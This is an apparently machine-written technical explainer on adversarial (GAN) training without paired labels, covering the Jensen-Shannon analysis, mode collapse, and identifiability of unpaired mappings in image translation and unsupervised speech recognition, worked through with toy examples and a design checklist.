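# Mode collapse and shortcut solutions in adversarial training without labels

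## What adversarial training asks of a generator

Adversarial training is a way to train a neural network without giving it the right answer for any particular input. The network that produces the outputs, such as pictures or strings of speech sounds, is the generator. A second network, the discriminator or critic, receives real examples mixed with the generator's outputs and is trained to tell them apart. The generator is trained to make that task harder, and training alternates between the two. The pair is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. "Adversarial training" also has an unrelated meaning, which is training a classifier on inputs altered to mislead it.

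Adversarial training needs only a collection of real outputs. Someone who wants a speech recogniser for a language with few transcribed recordings may still have many hours of untranscribed speech and plenty of text from books and websites. These are unpaired data, a set of inputs and a set of outputs with no record of which belongs to which. But a generator can meet the training goal, or come close to it, without doing what its designer intended. It may keep producing the same few outputs, which is mode collapse, or it may produce a perfectly realistic range of outputs but attach them to the wrong inputs. These two failures relate differently to the training objective, and the original mathematics of the method is enough to show why.

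### The game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, described training as a game between two players. The generator $G$ takes random noise $z$ and turns it into an output $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an output $x$, real or generated, and returns a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that $x$ is real. Both players act on one objective:

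$$V(D,G) = \underset{x\text{ real}}{\text{mean}}\;\log D(x) \;+\; \underset{z\text{ noise}}{\text{mean}}\;\log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

The first term is an average over real examples, and the second is an average over draws of noise. Real examples follow the target distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, which describes how often each possible output occurs in the real data. The first term is large when real examples get high scores, and the second is large when generated examples get low scores. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it.

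In each round, the training algorithm draws a small batch of noise and a batch of real examples, runs the noise through the generator, and adjusts the discriminator's parameters one step up the gradient of $V$. After $k$ such steps, it draws fresh noise and adjusts the generator's parameters one step down the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, which takes the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take far too much computation, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would overfit.

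The generator never receives a real example. Its only information about the data comes from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how a small change to an output would change that output's score.

That gradient can be very weak at the start of training. Discriminators usually compute a raw score and squash it into the range from 0 to 1. Early outputs are poor, so the discriminator scores them near 0, where $\log(1 - D)$ is almost flat with respect to the raw score. At $D = 0.01$, its slope has size 0.01, while the slope of $\log D$ has size 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that in practice the generator should maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. This variant has the same fixed point, but the analysis below applies to the original form.

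### What the generator minimises

Hold the generator fixed, and write $p_g$ for the distribution of its outputs. A single possible output $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))$ to the objective. If the discriminator is free to take any value at each $x$ separately, one can maximise this piece by itself. Setting its derivative to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

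$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If real and generated outputs are mixed in equal numbers, the best score for $x$ is the fraction of its appearances that are real.

Putting $D^*$ back into the objective leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator:

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. To compute it, take the average of the two, $m = \tfrac12(p_{\text{data}} + p_g)$, and then

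$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12 \sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x p_g(x)\log\frac{p_g(x)}{m(x)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, positive otherwise, and never more than $\log 2$ (about 0.693, using natural logarithms). The objective therefore reaches its minimum, $-\log 4 \approx -1.386$, exactly where $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. Against an optimal discriminator, adversarial training is distribution matching, in which the generator is trained to produce each kind of output as often as it appears in the real data.

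A coin is enough to see the numbers. Suppose the real data are half heads and half tails, and the generator always emits heads. The optimal discriminator gives heads a score of $0.5/(0.5+1) = 1/3$ and tails a score of $0.5/(0.5+0) = 1$. The objective is

$$\tfrac12\log\tfrac13 + \tfrac12\log 1 + \log\tfrac23 \approx -0.955$$

That value is 0.431 above the minimum. The divergence is half that gap, or 0.216 nats. The first row of the table shows this generator, and the other rows show generators that sometimes produce tails.

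| Generator emits heads | Best score for heads | Best score for tails | Objective | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 1.000 | −0.955 | 0.216 |
| 90% | 0.357 | 0.833 | −1.183 | 0.102 |
| 75% | 0.400 | 0.667 | −1.319 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.386 | 0 |

Even with a perfect discriminator, the penalty for favoring one output falls quickly as the generator moves away from full collapse. A generator that emits tails one time in ten has less than half the divergence of full collapse, and one that emits heads three times as often as tails has less than a sixth.

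If the distributions of real and generated outputs do not overlap, the divergence stays at its maximum, $\log 2$, no matter how close they are. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey of methods for speeding up image generators, notes that the discriminator can then separate the two sets without providing a useful training signal.

An objective with the right minimum also doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence for a procedure that changes the distribution $p_g$ directly in small steps, against a discriminator that is optimal at each step, whereas real training changes the parameters of a network. The proof relies on convexity (roughly, a bowl-shaped objective with a single lowest point). The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks acknowledges that deep networks updated through their parameters lack this property.

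### Noise in, or real inputs in

Everything up to this point concerns outputs alone. Whether that suffices depends on what goes into the generator.

When the input is random noise, any generator that produces the right distribution of outputs will do. If one noise vector gives a picture of a cat and another a picture of a dog, swapping the two pictures makes no difference, because the noise vectors have no meaning of their own.

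With real inputs, there is an intended mapping, the rule from input to output that the designer wants. In speech recognition, it might send each sound to its own phoneme, a unit of sound that distinguishes words, like the /p/ and /t/ of "pin" and "tin". We now need to distinguish two distributions. The joint distribution gives how often each combination of input and output occurs. The marginal distribution of the outputs gives only how often each output occurs, and is found by summing the joint distribution over the inputs.

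A toy language has two sounds, equally common in the recordings, and two phonemes, equally common in the text. Here are four generators, each with its joint distribution, output marginal and objective value under an optimal discriminator.

| Generator | p-sound → /p/ | p-sound → /t/ | t-sound → /p/ | t-sound → /t/ | Outputs /p/ : /t/ | Objective | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended mapping | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 : 50 | −1.386 | 100% |
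| Swapped | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 : 50 | −1.386 | 0% |
| Ignores the input, flips a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 : 50 | −1.386 | 50% |
| Always /p/ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 : 0 | −0.955 | 50% |

The top three rows have the same marginal but different joint distributions. The discriminator receives only the output string, so it cannot distinguish them. A discriminator that received both input and output could compare joint distributions, but it would need real pairs to learn from, and unpaired data contain none.

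Equal frequencies make the swap possible here. If the p-sound made up 60% of the recordings and /p/ made up 60% of the text, a swapped generator would emit /p/ only 40% of the time, and the marginals would no longer match. The generator that ignores its input could still match them by emitting /p/ at random 60% of the time. Asymmetries in how often sounds occur, or in the order in which they follow one another, can make an intended mapping identifiable, meaning that it is the only one consistent with the available data and the stated assumptions.

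*Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition* (Yang, Barkoczi et al., 2026) makes the same point by counting equations. It considers one sound in isolation, with the label frequencies already known. The unknowns are the probabilities of each speech unit given each label, so 100 speech units and 40 phoneme labels give 4,000 unknowns. The observed unit frequencies supply 100 equations, and requiring each phoneme's probabilities to sum to one adds at most 40 more. A model can therefore reproduce the observed frequencies exactly and still misclassify.

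The problem long predates this calculation and is not specific to speech. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) deals with turning photographs into paintings, or horses into zebras, using two unmatched collections of images. It points out that infinitely many mappings induce the same output distribution, and that a large enough network could map the inputs to any random permutation of the target images. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that should convert handwritten digits into printed ones but turns a handwritten 2 into a printed 9.

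### Missing the optimum, or reaching a wrong one

The generator in the last row of the table has collapsed. With an ideal discriminator, its objective is above the minimum, so a better generator exists and would have a lower objective value. Mode collapse in this sense is a failure to reach the optimum. Zhu and colleagues also treat it as a practical difficulty, which they met when optimising the adversarial objective on its own. Every input image maps to the same output, and training stops making progress.

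The swapped generator is already at the minimum of the objective. The optimal discriminator scores everything 0.5, and the gradient is zero. Longer training, a larger discriminator, or another thousand hours of unpaired speech from the same source won't change the generator. It is a shortcut solution, a generator that minimizes the adversarial objective without learning the intended mapping. Only information from outside the two marginals (a constraint on the generator, or a few known pairs) can distinguish it from the intended mapping.

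The problem is worse for anyone who picks models by their training loss. The last column shows that the swapped generator has a better objective value than the collapsed one, even though it gets none of the sounds right and the collapsed one gets half of them right.

All this assumes an ideal discriminator. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) observe that the divergence interpretation requires a very expressive class of discriminators and a very large number of examples, and that neither is available in practice. An unlimited discriminator would also be undesirable on finite data. They show that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a high-dimensional Gaussian and a finite sample drawn from it is $\log 2$, its maximum, so a generator that had learned the true distribution would look as bad as possible when compared with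 the sample. Discriminators of limited size avoid this problem, and the number of examples they need grows only slightly faster than their number of parameters. However, the distance they measure can be close to zero while the two distributions are far apart.

The two failures are therefore less distinct in real training, because a collapsed generator may also settle at something like an optimum if the discriminator is too weak to detect what is missing. A wrong mapping with exactly the right output distribution is an optimum however strong the discriminator is, as long as the discriminator can output a constant 0.5.

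### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Much current adversarial training is used to make image generators faster. Diffusion models build a picture from noise in many small steps, and distillation trains a student network to do it in one or two. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) did this with a single adversarial loss and reached a Fréchet inception distance (a gap between sets of generated and real images, lower being better) of 11.03 on the model SDXL. Its critic receives the text prompt along with the image, so it can learn from real pairs. More often the adversarial loss assists another one, as in *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), where the "real" examples are pictures made by the slower teacher model. The problem of learning without pairs returns with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language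 models represent texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated embeddings from one model's space to another's without pairs, with cosine similarity to the correct vectors as high as 0.96 (1 would be the same direction). It added three further constraints because adversarial losses alone do not guarantee that meaning survives, and kept the best of several starting points because training was unstable. Between images and text, the same method does little better than random matching, according to *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), whose non-adversarial alternative recovers a coarse alignment. Most earlier systems for unpaired speech recognition are adversarial, but *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) dropped the discriminator to make training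 more stable. It reports a 12.2% phone error rate on Mandarin, where the adversarial systems used for comparison failed to converge.

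## Checking whether unpaired data can determine the mapping

The swapped generator in the toy language had the same training loss as the intended mapping. Whether such a generator exists depends on the two datasets and on what the discriminator receives, not on the training run, so a designer can look for one before training. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) judges identifiability only by the optimal solutions of the training objective, whether or not training reaches one.

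### Reshuffling the inputs

Let $g$ be a mapping that matches the target distribution. Let $m$ be a measure-preserving automorphism, a reversible reshuffling of the inputs that leaves their overall distribution unchanged. For any set $B$ of outputs, write $g^{-1}(B)$ for the inputs that $g$ sends into $B$. Then

$$P\bigl(g(m(x)) \in B\bigr) = P\bigl(m(x) \in g^{-1}(B)\bigr) = P\bigl(x \in g^{-1}(B)\bigr) = P\bigl(g(x) \in B\bigr)$$

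The middle step uses only that $m(x)$ has the same distribution as $x$. So $g(m(x))$ has the same distribution as $g(x)$ and also matches the target distribution. If $g$ never sends two inputs to the same output, $g(m(x))$ differs from $g(x)$ wherever $m$ changes $x$.

Suppose two weather stations in the same climate keep undated logs, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. The Celsius readings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 5, so the Fahrenheit readings have mean 68 and standard deviation 9. The intended mapping is $1.8x + 32$. The reflection $m(x) = 40 - x$ leaves the Celsius distribution unchanged, and applying the intended mapping after it gives $104 - 1.8x$. This second formula converts 10°C to 86°F instead of 50°F, but it produces the same Fahrenheit distribution as the intended mapping, so undated readings cannot be used to determine which formula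 is correct, however many there are.

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$, the reflection is $m(x) = 2\mu - x$. Shrestha and colleagues use it to explain errors in a task where the system should rotate images of handwritten digits by 90 degrees. Their illustration treats the digits as points on a line with a Gaussian distribution. The intended mapping takes a 4 to a rotated 4. Applying the reflection first and then the same mapping takes that 4 to a rotated 3, yet the distribution of rotated digits does not change.

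The argument also runs backwards. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove that any two exact, invertible solutions $g$ and $g'$ differ by exactly one automorphism. To find it, apply $g'$ and then undo $g$. The first step carries the input distribution to the target and the second carries it back, so the round trip preserves the input distribution. There are therefore exactly as many invertible solutions as there are reshufflings of the inputs, counting the one that moves nothing. A designer who can list the reshufflings has listed every one-to-one way in which training could succeed on its own terms and still be wrong. (Generators that ignore their input and draw outputs at random are outside this count, because nobody can invert them.)

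Moriakov and colleagues proved this for CycleGAN, the image translation system of Zhu and colleagues. CycleGAN trains one generator in each direction and adds cycle consistency, which requires that translating an input and then translating it back returns the original. This requirement rules out no invertible solution. If the forward generator reshuffles the inputs before translating them, the backward generator can translate back and then undo the reshuffling, which recovers the original.

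### How common reshufflings are

Like the symmetric Gaussian, an asymmetric distribution has a reflection that preserves it. If a distribution on the line has positive density and no gaps, exactly two continuous, invertible maps preserve it. One leaves every value where it is, and the other sends the value at the 10th percentile to the value at the 90th, the 25th to the 75th, and so on. In one dimension, then, the only ambiguity is whether the mapping increases or decreases.

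Far more reshufflings are possible in higher dimensions. A round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation, so even in the plane it has infinitely many. Shrestha and Fu prove more generally that a nontrivial continuous reshuffling exists whenever the inputs have a continuous, positive density on a simply connected region (a region in one piece, where any loop can shrink to a point).

Moriakov and colleagues assume even less. Their theorem requires only that some part of the distribution is continuous, or that two separate outcomes have exactly the same probability. Their proof cuts the continuous part into intervals and exchanges two of equal length, or exchanges the two equally likely outcomes. A reshuffling built from cuts may be too jagged for a neural network to learn, so they also describe a smooth one. Suppose a smooth, invertible function $f$ turns Gaussian noise into realistic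 images. Then one can take an image, recover its noise, rotate the noise and apply $f$ again. Each rotation gives a smooth reshuffling of the images. They argue that invertible image generators such as Glow work well enough to make the assumption reasonable for natural images. Glow's performance is evidence that the assumption holds approximately, not a proof, but an approximate symmetry is enough to cause trouble when the discriminator is imperfect.

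With discrete data, however, the possible pairings depend on how often each item occurs. If every item has the same weight, any pairing satisfies the constraints, so two folders of ten distinct pictures each allow 3,628,800 pairings. If the frequencies differ, as in the 60:40 version of the toy language, some pairings fail. The literature sometimes overstates the problem. For example, de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019) write in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* that any pairing satisfies the constraints when both collections are discrete, without requiring equal weights.

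In practice, the problem is near-ties in frequency. Suppose two phonemes make up 3.0% and 3.1% of the text. In a sample of 10,000 independent sounds, a frequency of 3% has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. A million sounds would reduce the error to 0.017 points, enough to make the order clear if the speech and the text come from the same kind of material. If the recordings are phone calls and the text is Wikipedia, the frequencies may differ by more than 0.1 points no matter how much data is collected.

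### Why some systems work anyway

CycleGAN has produced many sensible translations, which is puzzling if infinitely many wrong ones have the same loss. The likely explanation is that training reaches some solutions more often than others.

de Bézenac and colleagues built a clean test of this from images of handwritten digits. In the first collection, zeros are on the left of the picture and ones are on the right. In the second, zeros are on the right and ones on the left. A designer might want to change each digit into the other and keep its position, or might want to keep the digit and move it across. Both intentions give rise to the same two collections, so the data can't favour either. CycleGAN's outputs fell in the target collection 99.9% of the time. It also scored 99.9% on the first intention and 0% on the second. In a simpler experiment with clouds of points in the plane, it learned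 a satisfactory mapping when the target was a shifted copy of the source, and a wrong one when the target was also rotated. The researchers conclude that CycleGAN has a bias towards mappings that change the data little.

Such a bias helps only if the intended mapping is a small change and the network's architecture favours small changes. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate a set of handwritten digits into itself, where the obvious solution is to leave each image unchanged. Their generator passed each image through a narrow layer and had no skip connections, which copy detail from input to output. When they ran a digit classifier on the results, they found that the system had learned to permute the digits, often in short cycles such as turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2. If a network represents a digit's identity separately from its handwriting style, permuting the ten identities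 leaves the overall distribution of images nearly unchanged, at least when the ten are about equally common.

The same researchers also trained a network with skip connections to translate between two types of magnetic resonance image of the brain. They suspected that left-right flips were a symmetry of the data. Flipping the trained network's outputs raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, even though such a flip would put a tumour in the wrong half of the brain. The match with the true images, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels in one direction of translation and from 26.2 to 15.6 in the other. The network itself had not learned to flip images. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the skip connections, but both fit the view that the choice between mappings came from the architecture rather than the loss.

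A good realism score doesn't show that the mapping is correct either. On the digit-rotation task, Shrestha and Fu compared the plain CycleGAN objective with their own method, which matches distributions separately for each digit label. The Fréchet inception distances for the rotated digits were almost the same, 16.11 and 16.07, but the average perceptual distance from each output to its correct image was 0.34 for CycleGAN and 0.11 for the method with labels. In *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, Shrestha and Fu (2025) found the same problem in flow matching, which has no discriminator and instead learns a velocity field that gradually carries one distribution into the other. Flow matching turned photographs of faces into cartoons of unrelated people.

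A preference for small changes doesn't help much in speech recognition, because a phoneme symbol doesn't resemble a stretch of audio and so no output is "nearly unchanged" from the input. The information that determines the mapping has to come from the statistics of the sequences.

### Three symbols in a cycle

A small artificial language shows how much the order of symbols can help determine the mapping. Its text has three symbols, and each step moves forward in the cycle A → B → C → A with probability 0.8 and backward with probability 0.2. The recordings contain three sounds, one for each symbol, and the task is to match each sound to its symbol. There are 6 possible assignments, which we can call relabelings.

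Each symbol makes up one third of a long text, so single-symbol frequencies leave all 6 relabelings possible. Pair frequencies narrow these to 3. AB, BC and CA each make up 26.7% of adjacent pairs, while BA, CB and AC each make up 6.7%. Exchanging any two symbols, such as B and C, turns the common pairs into rare ones, which rules out 3 relabelings. The rotation that turns A into B, B into C and C into A sends common pairs to common pairs, as does the reverse rotation, so pair frequencies can't distinguish either rotation from the correct assignment.

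Longer strings don't narrow down the mapping if the first symbol is equally likely to be A, B or C. A rotation then preserves the probability of every string of every length, so a discriminator would still be left with 3 candidates. A fixed first symbol removes the ambiguity. If every sentence begins with A, both rotations would make it begin with something else, so only the correct assignment fits the data.

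| Available statistics | Relabelings left |
|---|---|
| Single-symbol frequencies | 6 |
| Frequencies of adjacent pairs | 3 |
| Whole sequences, first symbol equally likely to be A, B or C | 3 |
| Whole sequences, first symbol always A | 1 |

What counts as a reshuffling therefore depends on the discriminator's input. If the input is short excerpts from the middle of sentences, the fixed start doesn't help, even though the data contains this information.

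### From relabelings to noisy sounds

In real recordings, a symbol doesn't always correspond to the same sound. Yang and colleagues address this harder case, in which each symbol can produce several speech units, each with its own probability. Their theory for sequences depends on two conditions.

The first is local structure. Each speech unit depends only on the symbol at its own position, and in the same way at every position. The second concerns a matrix with one row per position and one column per symbol, whose entries give how often each symbol occurs at each position in the text. This matrix must have full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. For the three-symbol language with A always first, the first three positions give

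$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.32 & 0.04 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is $0.8 \times 0.64 - 0.2 \times 0.04 = 0.504$. It isn't zero, so the matrix has full rank.

The matrix matters because it turns the problem into linear equations. With local structure, the frequency of a speech unit $x$ at position $n$ is

$$P_n(x) = \sum_c P_n(c)\,P(x \mid c)$$

The left side comes from the recordings and $P_n(c)$ comes from the text. The unknowns are the probabilities $P(x \mid c)$ that symbol $c$ produces unit $x$. If a unit makes up 90% of first positions, 12% of second positions and 42% of third positions, the first row gives 0.9 for A. With $p_B$ and $p_C$ as the other two unknowns, and A's contribution subtracted, the remaining rows give $0.8p_B + 0.2p_C = 0.12$ and $0.04p_B + 0.64p_C = 0.132$, so $p_B = 0.1$ and $p_C = 0.2$. We can therefore work out without any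 labelled recordings that A produces this unit 90% of the time, B 10% and C 20%.

Without the fixed start, every row would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so all three equations would require the unknowns to average 0.4. Infinitely many combinations satisfy that condition.

The rank condition also requires at least as many positions as symbols, so a language with 40 phonemes needs sequences at least 40 phonemes long. Later positions tend to contribute less and less. In the three-symbol language, the influence of the first symbol is multiplied by about 0.72 at each step, and after 20 steps every frequency is within about 0.1 percentage points of one third.

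### The error bound and its looseness

Equations with a unique solution are of limited comfort if a small error in the frequencies produces a large error in the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore bound the damage. Call the extra error the share of positions that a trained model gets wrong beyond what the best possible recogniser would get wrong. Let $p$ be the true distribution of sequences of $N$ speech units and $q$ the model's. Under the two conditions,

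$$\text{extra error} \;\le\; N^2\,\lVert P^{+}\rVert_1 \sum_{x_1,\ldots,x_N} \bigl|p(x_1,\ldots,x_N) - q(x_1,\ldots,x_N)\bigr|$$

Here $P^{+}$ is the left inverse of the matrix, the one that solves the equations above, and its norm is the largest absolute column sum. The sum on the right is the mismatch between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 2. If the mismatch is zero, the extra error is also zero, so the mapping is identifiable.

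The bound is numerically very loose. The proof introduces one factor of $N$ by replacing the true probabilities with the model's, one position at a time, and adding up the differences. It introduces the other by going from single positions to whole sequences. The first step also sets the probability of the most common symbol at each position to 1. If that probability is actually 10%, this alone makes the bound ten times larger.

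Suppose every sequence in the three-symbol language has length three and starts with A, while the probability of a forward step can vary. When that probability is 0.5, B and C are interchangeable, so a model that swaps them can still match the distribution of the unpaired data.

| Forward probability | Determinant | Multiplier in the bound | Mismatch when B and C are swapped | Bound on extra error | Actual extra error |
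|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.504 | 17.9 | 1.20 | 21.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.152 | 59.2 | 0.40 | 23.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.51 | 0.015 | 600 | 0.04 | 24.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 0 | none | 0.50 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 21 or 24 is uninformative. These bounds are roughly 40 to 50 times the true error rate, in a language with three symbols and sentences three symbols long.

As B and C become more alike, the swapped model still gets about half the positions wrong, but the mismatch that provides the training signal against the swap (last column) falls from 1.20 to 0.04. At a forward probability of 0.51, the sound for B occupies the second position in 51% of recordings if the labels are right and 49% if they are swapped. Even with the text frequencies known exactly, that gap reaches two standard errors only after about 2,500 recordings, so a discriminator trained on small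 batches would have difficulty detecting it.

### How well real text meets the conditions

Yang and colleagues computed the position matrix for the transcripts of LibriSpeech, a large collection of English audiobooks. The matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how close its columns are to being redundant, was about $3 \times 10^{-4}$. They consider this clearly non-zero and conclude that the condition probably holds in practice.

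That may be right, but a value this small still allows large errors. In the worst direction, the equations can magnify an error in the observed frequencies by the reciprocal of this value, about 3,300. If the same value applied to sequences of 100 symbols, the multiplier in the bound would be at least 3.3 million, and the mismatch would have to be below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to guarantee less than 10% extra error. No one can estimate a distribution over whole sentences anywhere near that accurately.

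Sampling noise is also a problem, because it alone makes the columns of an estimated matrix differ, so a matrix estimated from a finite sample almost always has full rank. With 100,000 sentences, the estimated frequency of a symbol that fills 3% of the places at some position has a standard error of about $5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is larger than the reported singular value. The researchers add that the singular value typically rises with more data, which is some evidence against noise, since noise shrinks as data accumulate. Shuffling the symbols within each sentence, which destroys all information about position, and computing the singular value again would test this directly. If the value for the real text isn't clearly higher than for the shuffled text, the positions contribute little in the weakest direction.

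The assumption of local structure is also an approximation. The /k/ in "key" differs slightly from the /k/ in "coo" because the tongue is already preparing for the vowel. Yang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to earlier systems that succeeded with a local mapping from speech segments to phonemes. Their analysis also assumes that the speech and text sequences have equal length, so the fifth speech unit always matches the fifth text symbol. In real audio, software has to estimate where one sound ends and the next begins, and a single missed boundary shifts every later position by one. This seems to me a bigger problem than the effect of neighboring vowels, because the theory relies on information from positions.

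They argue that, without further constraints, both conditions are also necessary. To show this for the rank condition, they construct a language in which each symbol is independent of its neighbours. All the information is then in the position frequencies, and if the matrix lacks full rank, there are more unknowns than equations. For local structure, they let the relation between symbols and sounds vary with position, and again several answers fit the data perfectly.

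These constructions prove that the theorem needs its conditions, but unpaired data can still narrow down the mapping for some languages that violate them. The three-symbol language without a fixed start has a position matrix of rank one, which excludes none of the 6 relabelings, but adjacent pairs exclude 3 of them. If the rank test fails, position frequencies are not enough, and the designer has to check pairs and longer strings, since neighbouring symbols in real text depend strongly on each other.

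In the earlier paper *A Theory of Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2023), Wang, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo developed a theory that deals directly with adversarial systems and tested it on synthetic languages. According to Yang and colleagues, the theory gives sufficient conditions for learning and further conditions under which training converges to the global optimum. It does not relate the training loss to the error rate when training stops short of that optimum, a gap the newer bound addresses.

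The bound also led Yang and colleagues to propose a training criterion with no discriminator. First fit a language model, which assigns a probability to every symbol sequence, to the text. Then adjust the sound probabilities to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log \sum_{c_1,\ldots,c_N} p_{\text{LM}}(c_1,\ldots,c_N)\; q(x^{(s)}_1,\ldots,x^{(s)}_N \mid c_1,\ldots,c_N)$$

where $x^{(s)}$ is the $s$-th of $S$ recordings. For each recording, the inner sum runs over all possible transcripts and weighs each by how plausible it is as text and how likely it is to produce those sounds. If the language model looks back only a few symbols, dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently. Otherwise a search can restrict it to promising transcripts. The attraction is that one loss trains a statistical recogniser in a single stage, where most earlier systems first learn a mapping and then train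 a second model on its output.

Yang and colleagues checked the bound in simulations with 4 speech units, 3 labels and sequences of length 3, and it held throughout. They kept the norm of the left inverse at 2 or below, so the simulations cover only well-behaved languages. They did not train a speech recogniser with the new criterion. The criterion may well be easier to optimise than an adversarial game, but it can't reduce the number of solutions, because it too compares only the distribution of recordings with the distribution the model predicts from text. In the three-symbol language without a fixed start, it would have the same three equally good minima.

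### A checklist for a new problem

1. Write down exactly what the discriminator will receive: single outputs, excerpts of a certain length, or whole sequences with their beginnings marked. Only statistics of that material can count.
2. List the changes to the inputs that would leave those statistics the same. Flips, rotations, reversed scales and exchanges of equally common classes are the usual suspects. For continuous data, assume that such changes exist, and ask which of them the chosen network could learn.
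3. For sequences, try the task on text alone. Split the text in two, replace the symbols in one half with arbitrary codes, and search for the assignment that best reproduces the pair and triple frequencies of the other half. Start the search from many random assignments. If a wrong assignment fits about as well as the right one, speech will not do better.
4. Don't test only exchanges of two symbols. In the three-symbol language every such exchange changes the pair frequencies, and the two rotations still go undetected.
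5. Repeat the test with text from a different source in place of the second half. Symbols that become confusable only then are at risk from a mismatch between the recordings and the text.
6. Compute the smallest singular value of the position matrix and compare it with the value for shuffled text. Check that sequences have at least as many positions as there are symbols, and that the boundaries between sounds are reliable enough for positions to mean anything.
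7. If a harmful reshuffling survives, decide before training what will exclude it. Labels that divide both collections into matching groups can do so, and under a further assumption of sparse structure even a single known pair can, as Shrestha and colleagues prove.

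## Recognising mode collapse

In mode collapse, the generator produces the wrong distribution of outputs, whereas the checklist above covers generators that produce the right distribution but attach the outputs to the wrong inputs. A mode is a peak of the target distribution or, more loosely, one kind of output, such as pictures of cats. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, complete collapse onto a single output is rare, but partial collapse is common. A partly collapsed generator might produce many pictures with the same colours and textures, or the same dog from several angles.

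### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Suppose the discriminator stops changing. Only the second term of the objective then depends on the generator, and an average is lowest when every term in it is as low as possible:

$$\min_G\; \underset{z\text{ noise}}{\text{mean}}\;\log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr) = \log\bigl(1 - \max_x D(x)\bigr)$$

The best reply therefore maps every $z$ to the single highest-scoring output. Nothing in this expression rewards variety. The discriminator scores outputs one at a time, so the thousandth copy of a picture gets the same score as the first. (PacGAN, a method for increasing diversity, shows the discriminator several outputs together for this reason.)

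The coin example from the first section shows what happens when the two networks take turns responding perfectly to each other. Suppose the generator starts out almost right, producing 51% heads.

| Round | Generator emits | Best score for heads | Best score for tails | Objective after the discriminator's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% heads | 0.495 | 0.505 | −1.386 |
| 2 | 100% tails | 1.000 | 0.333 | −0.955 |
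| 3 | 100% heads | 0.333 | 1.000 | −0.955 |
| 4 | 100% tails | 1.000 | 0.333 | −0.955 |

If the discriminator scores tails even slightly higher than heads in round 1, the generator produces only tails. The discriminator then lowers its score for tails, the generator switches to heads, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

The *Tutorial* describes this as swapping the order of two operations. The goal is $\min_G \max_D V$, where the discriminator is re-optimised for every candidate generator and so exposes a collapsed one. In $\max_D \min_G V$, the generator is optimised against a discriminator whose scores are already fixed. For the coin, both orders give the same value, −1.386, but they differ in which generators are optimal. In the second order, the best discriminator scores both sides 0.5, and a generator that always produces heads then does as well as a fair coin. Alternating gradient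 steps don't clearly favour either order, and the *Tutorial* warns that in practice they often behave like the second.

Real training takes small steps instead of perfect replies, and a small step from 51% heads would land near 50%, where it should. The trouble starts when the generator moves further than the discriminator's latest scores justify. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, express this with a gradient that has two parts. Let $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ be the parameters of the two networks, $f$ the objective, and $\theta_D^K$ the discriminator's parameters after $K$ further updates. Then

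$$\frac{df}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which treats the discriminator as fixed. The second term accounts for how the discriminator would change in response to the generator. If the generator moves towards a single output, the discriminator will lower that output's score, and the second term accounts for this drop in advance. Unrolling means simulating the $K$ updates and differentiating through them. The second term is zero if the discriminator is already at its optimum.

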